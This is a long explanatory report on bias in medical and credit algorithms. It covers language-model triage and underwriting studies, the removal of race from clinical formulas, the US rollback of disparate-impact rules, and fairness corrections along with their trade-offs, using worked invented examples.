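An audit of accuracy would have missed it too. On the 60 cases used to check accuracy, the models' average errors for the Black and white versions differed by at most 0.034 levels. The models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so rating some Black patients one level more urgent often brought the models closer to the hospital's rating.

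This bias runs in the opposite direction from the one in the care-management software, which gave Black patients too little help, so a correction that assumed models always underestimate Black patients' needs would make this bias worse. Unneeded urgent care can also do harm, because emergency departments have limited staff and unnecessary tests and admissions carry risks.

The experiment can't show where the models' preference came from, because it doesn't compare their answers with their training text. The models may have learned it from medical writing or acquired it later, for example during training meant to make them fairer.

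Paired cases can also understate bias. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) points out that few aspects of a trait as complex as ethnicity are as easy to change as a name. Two real patients of different races may also differ in their insurance, their address and the words a doctor used to describe them. A test that changes one word holds all of these fixed, so it can miss bias that depends on them.

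### The words in doctors' notes

The language of medical notes can be biased even if a model never makes a decision. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* blanked out words in 98 sentences from hospital notes and varied the patient's race and gender. In the notes, "refused" appeared about twice as often for Black patients as for white patients (15.4 versus 7.8 times per 10,000 words), as did "requesting" (8.5 versus 4.5).

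ClinicalBERT was trained on these notes, but it gave "requested", "agreed" and "declined" lower probabilities for Black patients than for white men. It was therefore less likely to portray Black patients as making decisions, whether they were cooperating or resisting. Of the 32 significant differences between groups, 21 ran in the opposite direction to the notes, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients.

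This bias is new compared with the hospital notes. It may still be inherited, because ClinicalBERT began as BERT, a general language model already trained on other text. The comparison is also imperfect because the word counts cover all the notes about Black patients, while the test sentences state the patient's race. Doctors may write differently in sentences that mention race, and those sentences are the most likely to have shaped the model's predictions.

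### Removing race from medical formulas

Many older medical tools explicitly use race. Durham (2025) counted 42 risk calculators, 15 medications, five medical devices, five laboratory results and one therapy recommendation that still took race or ethnicity into account in March 2025. One is a common lung test that uses a different expected lung capacity for Black patients, which can make it harder for them to join a transplant waiting list.

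The best evidence on what happens when race is removed from a medical formula comes from kidney disease. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and the standard formulas previously raised the result for Black patients by about 16 to 21%. In the US, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would have received a result of 21 or 22, and so would have had to get sicker before their waiting time started.

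Laboratories phased out the adjustment in 2022. Oza (2026) reports in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* that the US transplant network also made hospitals correct the waiting times of Black patients already on the list. Khazanchi and colleagues (2026) studied the results. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, more than 21,000 candidates gained waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years. Among Black candidates, the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings.

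This was a national policy change, not a randomised trial, so other changes over the same period may have contributed. It does show that a health system can replace a formula and also compensate patients for the years they lost under the old one, which a new formula alone would not have done.

The adjustment itself came from studies in which Black participants had better measured kidney function, on average, than others with the same blood test result. The formula applied that average difference to every Black patient.

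Removing race from the formula for kidney function did not eliminate error. In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, Inker and colleagues (2021) compared the old formula and a new one without race against direct measurements. The old formula overestimated the kidney function of Black patients by a median of 3.7 units and that of other patients by 0.5. The new formula underestimated it by 3.6 units for Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 for others. The gap between the groups' errors grew from 3.2 units to 7.5 and reversed direction.

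Whether that is an improvement depends on the harm each error does. An estimate that is too high can delay a transplant, and one that is too low can lead a doctor to prescribe too small a dose. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a group of US pharmacy organisations called for race-free estimates in medication decisions too.

Other specialties have made similar changes. An expert panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society decided in 2023 against considering race when interpreting lung tests, as *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes. Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) reports that the PREVENT equations, which estimate heart disease risk without using race, became the standard in March 2026. In November, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) noted that a growing number of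 specialties and institutions had moved away from race-based tools.

Race has a different role in formulas that rate hospitals and clinics. Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, rates dialysis centres by comparing their patients' deaths with the number a formula expects. In July 2025, the agency that runs Medicare stopped collecting some of the race and ethnicity data used in the formula. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations...* (2026) describes a November 2026 analysis of the likely effects. Thousands of centres could appear to perform better or worse even if their care stayed the same, and the ratings may influence where patients go.

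Suppose, for example, that 20% of group A's dialysis patients and 15% of group B's die each year, and the groups are the same size nationally. A formula that omits race predicts that 17.5% of any centre's patients will die each year. Two centres each treat 100 patients, and each has exactly the number of deaths normal for its mix of the two groups.

| | Centre 1 (20 from A, 80 from B) | Centre 2 (80 from A, 20 from B) |
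|---|---|---|
| Actual deaths | 16 | 19 |
| Expected deaths, with race | 16 | 19 |
| Expected deaths, without race | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Actual deaths relative to expected, without race | 9% fewer | 9% more |

If two centres give equally good care, the formula without race gives a worse rating to the one that treats more patients from the higher-risk group. That centre might then be more reluctant to accept such patients. But if patients in group A die more often because dialysis centres across the country treat them badly, the formula with race would count those deaths as normal, and no centre would get a worse rating for them.

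## What have audits of credit models found?

Credit models predict repayment, which is mainly what a lender wants to know, so they rely less on a proxy than the medical software that used cost to measure illness. Their main weakness is the records they learn from, which contain less information about some groups than others and can't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

### How repayment records become a price

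Lenders build credit models from records of past loans. Each record lists what the lender knew when the borrower applied, such as income, debts and credit history, and whether the borrower later defaulted, which usually means falling several months behind on payments. The model learns from these records to estimate the probability that an applicant will default. The traditional method, logistic regression, multiplies each detail by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

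The lender can then reject everyone whose probability is above a cutoff, or use the probability to set an interest rate. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, pays 5% for its own money and recovers 60% of the amount lent when someone defaults. To break even on borrowers with a default probability of p, it has to charge a rate r that satisfies

(1 − p)(1 + r) + 0.6p = 1.05

The rate is 5.9% if p is 2% and 7.9% if p is 6%. A model that gives a group higher estimates can therefore make the group's members pay more, even if the lender approves all of them.

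Lenders have repayment data only for the applicants they approved, a problem known as selective labels. Auditors who have only this data can't tell which rejections were mistakes.

### Do more flexible models widen the gaps?

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) is the closest test in lending of whether a wider search over models increases disparities. The researchers used data on about 9.4 million US mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013 to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within three years. They compared logistic regression with more flexible machine-learning models, including a random forest. None of the main models used race, but the mortgage data recorded it, so the researchers could compare racial groups afterwards.

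The flexible models predicted default more accurately, but the benefits were uneven. Fuster and colleagues found that about 65% of white and Asian borrowers had a lower predicted risk of default under these models than under the older ones, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

They then put the predictions into a simple model of a market in which lenders compete and charge for risk. The flexible technology slightly increased the number of people who could borrow. It also widened the differences in interest rates between racial groups and within them.

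A flexible model could widen a gap without learning anything about race. In the invented example below, default depends only on how much of their credit limit people use, so the two groups have the same default rate at each level of use.

| Share of credit limit used | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in group A | 75 | 90 | 75 |
| People in group B | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Actual default rate | 2% | 2% | 8% |
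| Prediction of a straight-line model | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Prediction of a flexible model | 2% | 2% | 8% |

The straight-line model predicts an average default rate of 4% for both groups. The flexible model predicts 3.9% for group A and 4.5% for group B. It lowers the predicted risk only for people with medium use, who make up 38% of group A but 17% of group B. The gap between its predictions matches the gap between the groups' actual default rates, which the straight-line model was too simple to capture.

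A flexible model could also widen a gap by inferring people's race from other details, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. Suppose 4% of group A and 6% of group B default, whatever their other circumstances. The groups are the same size, and 20% of group A and 80% of group B live in the north of a city. A model given only addresses will predict a default rate of 5.6% in the north and 4.4% in the south. A lender using these predictions would charge group A members in the north for a risk they don't have, because most people who live there are in group B. If the lender included each person's group in the data, the address would no longer affect the prediction.

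To separate the two explanations, Fuster and colleagues trained each model with and without race. If the flexible models did better mainly because they could infer race, logistic regression should have come close to matching them once it was given each borrower's race. Adding race helped logistic regression very little, so the researchers attribute the wider disparities primarily to flexibility.

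A lender that removes race and every obvious stand-in for it could therefore see disparities grow when it adopts a more flexible model. But this growth is not necessarily bias amplification. In the example with credit limits, the flexible model's gap equals the gap in the recorded defaults, so the model does not amplify it. The defaults may still reflect societal bias, for instance if some groups get worse loans or lose their jobs first.

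The study is also limited as evidence about search because it compares a few kinds of model and doesn't track the disparity as a developer tries more of them. Its borrowers had all been approved, and its interest rates come from a simulated market, so it doesn't measure what real lenders did with such models.

### Thin and noisy credit files

Flexible models can find more patterns in a credit file, but they can't supply information the file lacks. Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured the effect of this limit in *How Costly is Noise?*. They linked the anonymised credit reports of 50 million Americans to property records, lender data and a marketing database that included personal characteristics. They then tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted whether mortgage applicants would later default.

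Blattner and Nelson included rejected applicants by looking at those applicants' other debts. Someone who can't get a mortgage may still have a car loan, and their credit report shows whether they repaid it. This is a substitute for the missing mortgage outcome, but among approved borrowers, default on other debts correlated strongly with default on the mortgage.

The scores were 7 to 9% less accurate for minority and low-income applicants, as measured by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who defaults had a worse score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. If the AUC were 0.80 for one group, an AUC 9% lower would be 0.73. The share of the variation in defaults that the scores explained was also 16 to 18% lower for these groups.

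A poorly fitted model could cause this difference in accuracy. If scores depend on patterns that hold mainly for the majority, as in the hospital example with chest pain and fatigue, a separate model for each group should help. Blattner and Nelson tried this, and also tried giving minority applicants more weight in training. They used logistic regression and advanced machine-learning models that drew on hundreds of features from the credit reports. Neither change narrowed the difference much, and adding race to the models brought only limited gains.

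Most of the problem came from the files themselves. A "thin" file covers only a few loans or a few years, so it is little help in predicting how its owner will handle the next loan. Differences in past defaults, the variety of accounts and the amount of information on file explained roughly half of the accuracy gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no recorded defaults. Blattner and Nelson suggest that lenders may report defaults differently across groups, or that default may be harder to predict for some groups, which extra data might not fix.

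Blattner and Nelson also estimated the effect on mortgage approvals, using a law that requires US regulators to check whether banks serve their local communities. Banks lend more just before these checks, so they approve some people whom they would normally reject. The more often these extra borrowers default compared with the bank's other customers, the more informative the bank's normal screening must be. From this and other evidence, they estimated that the random error in credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

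Noise doesn't always reduce a group's approval rate. In the invented example below, creditworthiness has the same average in both groups and a standard deviation of 1. The score's random error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for group A and 1.1 for group B. The lender knows how reliable each score is and approves people whose expected creditworthiness is above its minimum.

| Lender's minimum, relative to the average applicant | Group A approved | Group B approved |
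|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation below | 71% | 77% |
| At the average | 50% | 50% |
| Half a standard deviation above | 29% | 23% |
| One standard deviation above | 13% | 7% |

The lender has less information about group B, so, like any well-fitted scorer, it treats people in that group as closer to average. It therefore approves a larger share of group B than of the other group when its minimum score is low, and a smaller share when the minimum is high. It makes more mistakes about group B wherever the minimum is set.

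In Blattner and Nelson's model of the US mortgage market, noise in credit scores reduced minority approvals. Making the scores equally precise for every group would shrink the disparities in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would correct mistaken rejections of loans that were worth making given what lenders could know in advance.

Blattner and Nelson estimated what would happen with better information but did not test a way to provide it. Their estimates still show why trying more models on the same files has limited value. A feedback loop also helps to preserve the disparity, even without bias in the model. People who can't borrow don't build up a repayment history, so unequal access to credit now leads to unequal information later.

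### Do algorithms discriminate less than loan officers?

A credit model can disadvantage some groups and still be fairer than the people it replaces. Loan officers may treat applicants differently because of race, and they often have some freedom in setting the price of a loan. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) compared traditional lenders with fintech lenders, which take applications online and rely largely on algorithms.

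It is usually hard to tell whether a higher interest rate reflects discrimination or risk. Bartlett and colleagues avoided much of this problem by studying loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that cover the losses when borrowers default. Their guarantee fee depends on the borrower's credit score and on the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A lender that has paid this fee no longer bears the default risk, so that risk can't justify charging different rates to borrowers with the same fee.

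In the 2019 draft, Bartlett and colleagues found that Latino and Black borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more in interest on mortgages to buy a home and 0.036 points more when refinancing. On a $300,000 home purchase loan, the difference is about $237 in the first year. The gap was about 40% smaller at fintech lenders than at face-to-face lenders. They also estimated that lenders rejected 740,000 to 1.3 million minority applications between 2009 and 2015 because of discrimination, but they found no discrimination in fintech lenders' approvals.

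The advantage of algorithms was less clear in the version that Bartlett and colleagues published in 2022. For loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap in interest rates was similar at fintech and other lenders. Fintech lenders had smaller gaps only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. These were loans issued between 2009 and 2015, and refinancing loans issued in 2018 and 2019. Across all lenders, the gaps cost minority borrowers over $450 million a year.

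Evidence on approvals is harder to interpret than evidence on prices. The guarantee removes default risk as a reason to charge more, but a lender may still reject an applicant for reasons that the data don't record. Fintech lenders may also attract different applicants than other lenders do.

A pricing algorithm can produce a racial gap without personal dislike of any group. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that lenders charge more where they face little competition or where borrowers are unlikely to shop around. An algorithm searching for the most profitable price would charge these borrowers more even without data on their race. If these borrowers are disproportionately Black or Latino, the result is a racial gap in prices that is unrelated to repayment. The researchers note in their draft that this pricing is legal in itself, but not if it results in discrimination.

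### Language models given mortgage applications

Language models can also assess loan applications, even without being trained on repayment records for the purpose. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) took real US mortgage applications, changed the applicant's race and credit score, and asked models from three leading companies whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

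The models recommended rejecting Black applicants more often than otherwise identical white applicants, and charging them higher interest rates. Black applicants needed a credit score about 120 points higher to be approved as often as white applicants, and about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate. US credit scores usually run from 300 to 850, so 120 points can separate a mediocre borrower from an excellent one. The disparities were largest for applicants with low scores and for risky loans.

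Simply instructing the model to decide without bias removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates by about 60%. But in the emergency-department study by Wang, Wang and Yang, telling every agent to correct its own bias widened the gap, so a lender would have to test such an instruction on its own model and task before relying on it.

The test states each applicant's race, which a lender's system normally would not. A name or address on a real application could still suggest race, but the experiment doesn't show whether the same instruction would work on these weaker clues. The models tested are from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may be a different size in current ones.

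Knowing race barely improved the predictions of conventional credit models trained on repayment, but it strongly affected the advice of language models trained mostly on general text. The language models' bias probably comes from associations in that text or from later training, since they had no repayment data that could have taught them to use race this way.

### The US withdraws from disparate impact

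US lending law has traditionally covered two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, such as charging Black borrowers more because they are Black. Disparate impact means disadvantaging a protected group without justification, whether or not anyone intended to. The wider disparities in Fuster and colleagues' study would count as disparate impact if they were unjustified, because the models never used race.

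The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. From 1977, Regulation B referred to an "effects test", which allowed claims based on disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes Regulation B, proposed removing the test. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the change as proposed.

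The final rule appeared on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency's page on the regulation, the rule does three things:

- It removes the effects test and states that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability.
- It narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, which now focuses on statements of an intention to discriminate.
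- It restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lenders set up for groups that have had poor access to credit. Lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies.

The restriction on special programmes may also affect future data. A programme that lends to people with thin files gives them a chance to build the repayment history that Blattner and Nelson found to be missing. The NCUA's *HUD Leads Interagency Rescission* (2026) explains that in August 2026 the CFPB and six other agencies withdrew a 2022 statement that had encouraged lenders to create such programmes.

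The legal dispute is mainly about what Congress meant in the 1970s. The CFPB argues that the act's wording doesn't cover unintended effects. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the agency also points out that the Supreme Court has not held that disparate-impact claims are available under every anti-discrimination law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), a commentary by industry lawyers, defends the rule as a return to the text of the law. It criticises regulators for relying on broad theories of disparate impact without showing what caused the disparities.

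Opponents reply that the 1977 regulation based its effects test on the act's legislative history. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the CFPB is going against 50 years of consistent decisions by Congress, the courts and regulators. The National Fair Housing Alliance adds in *NFHA Sues CFPB* that the change increases the risk of harm from lenders' algorithms.

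Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Two non-profits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026 with two fair-lending consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI. They argue that the CFPB exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and did not follow the required procedures. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports that they also argue the rule is invalid because of how the CFPB's acting director was appointed. A court that accepted this argument could strike down the rule without deciding whether the act covers disparate impact.

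The National Urban League (a civil rights organisation) and an association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them with the Legal Defense Fund, sets out their case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). They argue that discrimination persists, sometimes in new forms in AI-based financial products. As evidence, Rouzer cites data showing that applicants of colour were denied mortgages at higher rates in 2023, even after accounting for credit score, income and loan size.

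That comparison shows a disparity but can't identify the cause. Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that the same score can be less informative for a minority applicant. A lender that gave less weight to scores from thin files would treat two people with equal scores differently, even if it ignored their race. Legally, such a policy could have a disparate impact without being disparate treatment.

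The CFPB's rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that this act allows disparate-impact claims. The act doesn't apply to most car loans, credit cards or business loans, so the new Regulation B makes the most difference for those kinds of credit.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave up disparate-impact claims, which it had brought under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its general power to stop unfair business practices. In 2022, for example, it settled a case against the car dealer Passport Automotive, which it accused of charging Black and Latino customers higher financing costs and fees. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact as a Basis for Section 5 Claims* describes this case and the new policy.

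The FTC now says it never had the authority to bring such claims. It also objects to them in principle, because they require a race-based analysis of outcomes and, in its view, have no clear limit, since "almost any conceivable policy or practice affects different groups differently". The FTC will continue to bring disparate-treatment claims under the credit act.

Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* disputes the FTC's account of its powers and says the credit act allows disparate-impact claims. It also says the FTC should investigate racial gaps in credit scores.

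The objection about limits is weaker if, as Black and colleagues describe, a lender can defend a practice that its business needs. But the defence costs money even when it succeeds, so lenders still have a reason to oppose the rule.

Some states are moving in the opposite direction. By early September 2026, California's legislature had passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement of its lending and housing discrimination laws (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that lenders could comply only by making race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

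The strength of this argument depends on how a lender would comply. Setting a lower cutoff for Black applicants would use race in individual decisions, which is disparate treatment. A lender could instead search for a less discriminatory model that doesn't use race. It would need data on race to compare candidate models, but every applicant would face the same model and cutoff. The association could still call the choice race-conscious, because the lender used data on race to pick the model.

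Some disparities would remain even if courts allowed this approach. When a disparity comes from thin credit files, a lender may search in good faith and find no fairer model that is equally accurate. The lender would then not have to change its model under a disparate-impact rule that requires only a less discriminatory alternative.

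## Which corrections reduce bias, and where do they fail?

Developers can correct a model by changing the data before training, the objective during training or the cutoff for decisions afterwards. Any of these can narrow a measured gap between groups, often with little loss of accuracy. But a correction works on the gap the developer chose to measure, and it can leave other groups worse off or stop working when the model is applied to new people.

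### One example, three corrections

Suppose a city checks benefit applications for serious errors. The invented table below sorts 200 old applications, 100 from each of two groups, by two clues, missing documents and several addresses on file.

| Clues in the application | Group A, errors | Group A, no errors | Group B, errors | Group B, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 1 | 16 | 4 |
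| Several addresses only | 2 | 5 | 18 | 14 |
| Missing documents only | 9 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Neither | 5 | 65 | 3 | 38 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 40 | 60 |

A model given only the clues makes the fewest mistakes by flagging every type of application in which more than half had errors. It therefore flags applications with both clues (20 of 25 had errors) and those whose only clue is several addresses (20 of 39). Among people whose applications had no errors, it flags 7.5% of group A and 30% of group B.

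Reweighting changes how much each record counts in training:

1. Work out how many records of each kind there would be if errors were equally common in both groups. Here 30% of all applications had errors, so each group would have 30 with errors and 70 without.
2. Divide that number by the actual one. Records with errors get a weight of 30/20, or 1.5, in group A and 0.75 in group B. Records without errors get 0.875 and 1.17.
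3. Train the model on the weighted records.

In the weighted data, most applications with several addresses but no missing documents have no errors, so the model stops flagging them. Most applications with missing documents but not several addresses now have errors, so the model starts flagging those. The false-positive rates become 12.5% and 13.3%.

A developer can also leave the records alone and add a penalty to the objective:

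mistakes + λ × gap in false-positive rates, in percentage points

1. Set λ to zero and train the model.
2. If the gap is above the chosen limit, raise λ and train again.
3. Keep the first model that meets the limit.

The first model fails a 5-point limit because its gap is 22.5 points. At λ = 0.1, the best rule flags only applications with both clues, and the gap is 5.4 points. At λ = 0.3, training produces the same rule as reweighting, with a gap of 0.8 points.

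Another objective minimises the error rate of whichever group is worst off. After each round of training, the algorithm gives more weight to the group with the higher error rate. In the earlier hospital example, this method would choose the fatigue rule, which misdiagnosed at most 15% of either group. It would change nothing for the benefit applications, because the original rule is wrong about 24% of group B and every other rule is wrong about more of them. The method counts all mistakes equally, even though most of those about group B are false accusations.

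The third correction changes the cutoff but not the trained model. If the model scores each application by the share of similar applications that had errors, the four rows of the table score 80%, 51%, 48% and 7%.

1. Calculate each group's false-positive rate at every possible cutoff.
2. Choose a cutoff for each group so that the two rates are close.
3. Apply each group's cutoff to its new applications.

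Cutoffs of 50% for group A and 60% for group B give false-positive rates of 7.5% and 6.7%. However, to apply them, the city needs to know each applicant's group, and it treats identical applications differently. It investigates an applicant with several addresses and complete documents if they are in group A, but not if they are in group B.

| | Group A wrongly flagged | Group B wrongly flagged | Errors found, of 60 | Total mistakes |
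|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6 | 18 | 40 | 44 |
| Reweighting or penalty | 10 | 8 | 32 | 46 |
| Separate cutoffs | 6 | 4 | 22 | 48 |

The corrections lower accuracy by only 1 or 2 percentage points, but separate cutoffs almost halve the number of errors found. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrongful investigation does compared with a missed error, which accuracy doesn't measure.

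### Why equal error rates and equal meaning conflict

Separate cutoffs also change what a flag means. Half of the flagged people in group A had made errors, compared with 80% in group B. This share is called the positive predictive value, or PPV. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows how it is tied to the error rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates, PPV is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and p is the base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome. The model correctly flags a share p(1 − FNR) of the group, and for each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these gives the share of the group flagged wrongly, and dividing by 1 − p, the share without the outcome, gives the FPR. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but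 different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ.

Chouldechova used this to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. In records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Suppose that in both groups a high-risk rating is right 60% of the time and 30% of reoffenders are not rated high risk. The formula then gives false-positive rates of 49% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, so ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right.

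Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a broader version with three standards: equal distributions of scores, equal distributions among people with the same outcome, and scores that mean the same in each group. When base rates differ, no useful score meets any two unless it predicts perfectly. Averages show why the first two conflict. Suppose that in both groups, people who will repay a loan score 70 on average and people who won't score 30. A group in which 60% will repay then averages 54, and one in which 40% will repay averages 46. These averages match only if repayers and defaulters score the same, which makes the score useless.

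Matsui Smola and Smola's main theorem is that two groups can pass every test on any finite list of fairness tests and still differ, even when their base rates are equal. The proof represents the difference between the two groups' data as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each test as a direction in that space. A test detects nothing if the vector is at right angles to its direction, and a finite list always leaves some directions uncovered.

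The theorem counts any difference between the groups' data as potentially unfair, including differences that few people would object to. It shows that a checklist can't certify a model as fair, but it doesn't show that every model that passes a checklist does harm. Under fairly standard assumptions, Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that adding well-chosen tests shrinks the largest difference that can remain.

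*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) avoids part of the conflict by requiring scores to mean the same in each group, but requiring equal error rates only for the decisions based on them. Suppose half of group A and a fifth of group B have made errors, with 100 people in each group. In group A, 50 people score 80% and 50 score 20%. In group B, 32 score 50% and 68 score 6%. If these scores are accurate, a single cutoff of 50% misses a fifth of the errors and wrongly flags a fifth of the other people in both groups. However, a flag is right 80% of the time in group A and 50% in group B. The method also works only if the scores are spread in a particular way.

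*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness, and notes that in criminal justice, base rates differ far more between men and women than between racial groups. A group's false-positive rate also depends on who else is scored. If 60 more people in group B sent the city simple, faultless applications, the original model's false-positive rate for the group would fall from 30% to 15%, even though the same 18 people would still be wrongly investigated.

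These results rule out perfect equality on several measures at once, but a correction can still narrow more than one gap. In the benefit example, reweighting cut the gap in false-positive rates from 22.5 points to 0.8, in false-negative rates from 55 points to 17.5, and in PPV from 15 points to 14.

### Writing the missing examples

Reweighting can't help much when a group has only a handful of relevant records, because it makes the model rely heavily on those few. Wang and colleagues faced this problem with the science-marking software described earlier. Top-scoring answers by pupils still learning English are rare, so the software learns what a good answer looks like mainly from fluent speakers. Their method writes extra examples:

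1. Take a top-scoring answer by a fluent speaker and any answer by a pupil learning English.
2. Ask a language model, GPT-4o, to express the content of the first in the style of the second.
3. Train another model to tell real answers from generated ones, and discard any generated answer that it considers less than 60% likely to be real.
4. Add the remaining answers to the training data with the top mark.

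They tested this on five questions from a Californian science test. Each question had about 200,000 answers, but they trained on only 1% of the training data to simulate a shortage. That left between 5 and 26 top-scoring answers by English learners for each question. The table averages their results over the five questions. Amplification is how much fluent speakers' lead in top marks exceeds their lead under human marking.

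| 20 answers added to the training data | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 1.19 |
| Copies of existing answers | 1.17 |
| Paraphrases of existing answers | 1.31 |
| Generated by the new method | 0.67 |
| More real answers by English learners | 0.90 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the results varied considerably between training runs. On the question with the most amplification, the new method increased amplification from 1.56 to 1.70 points. Adding real answers also increased it, so the shortage of examples may not have been the main problem for that question.

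The method also assumes that a generated answer still deserves the top mark, but the filter only checks whether the answer looks real, not whether the rewriting changed the science. Wang and colleagues note that content and style may be inseparable in tests that also mark pupils on language. Because they compare the software's marks with human marks, they can't detect any bias the two share.

### What does fairness cost in accuracy?

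Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use COMPAS to argue that people overstate this drawback. The logistic regression they trained on COMPAS's own ratings amplified the racial disparity, moving the disparate impact ratio about 20% further from 1. They conclude that the model caused 20.58% of the final bias and the data caused the rest. But 20.58% is the increase relative to the original bias, and the increase is 17% of the final bias.

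Some of this amplification may come from the cutoff. COMPAS rates people from 1 to 10, and the study reduced this to "high" or "low" risk. The main text counts 6 and above as high, but the appendix counts 5 and above. If the regression gives each person the more likely label, it exaggerates a skew wherever its predictions are uncertain, as in the example of the nurses and doctors. The study didn't test whether another cutoff would remove the effect. Its 60,789 records also mix three kinds of rating, for reoffending, violence and failure to appear in court.

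The article also reports that being Black raised a person's rating by 12 to 19% when other characteristics, including criminal history, were held constant. However, the dataset variables it lists don't include a count of past arrests or convictions. If COMPAS gave higher ratings to people with longer records, that could appear in the analysis as an effect of race.

To measure the trade-offs of fairness, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a series of models with different weights and labels. They picked one that classified Black defendants and other defendants as low risk at nearly the same rate, then compared its predictions with records of who reoffended within two years. The figures below come from their counts for 1,244 people.

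| | Usual model | Model with equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants rated high risk | 218 of 621 | 14 of 621 |
| Other defendants rated high risk | 82 of 623 | 9 of 623 |
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 231 of 441 | 421 of 441 |
| Others rated high risk | 90 of 803 | 3 of 803 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 66% |

The second model achieved equality by rating 98% of people low risk. Rating everyone low risk would have been 65% accurate, so the model had almost no ability left to distinguish people by risk.

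Trying to equalise error rates reduced accuracy much less. In a second set of models, accuracy against the same records fell from 76.5% to 75.9%. The gap in how often Black and other defendants were wrongly rated high risk shrank from 17 points to 5. But among people who did reoffend, the gap in low-risk ratings shrank only from 26 points to 21.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that these records measure arrests, which are biased. They cite estimates that Black people account for 29% of US drug arrests but 12.5% of illegal drug users. A model that predicts arrests less well might therefore predict crime just as well. This is a good reason to distrust the measured loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that the true loss is small, because nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes. A model that rates almost everyone low risk would also miss most reoffenders, whatever records a court used.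 The COMPAS results suggest that making error rates somewhat fairer reduces accuracy only a little, while equalising selection rates reduces it a lot.

Biased labels also limit the corrections. Reweighting the benefit applications assumes that errors should be equally common in both groups. This moves the data closer to the truth if caseworkers found more errors in group B's files because they searched them harder. But if group B really did make more errors, perhaps because the forms were available in only one language, reweighting moves the data further from the truth. The records alone can't show which is the case.

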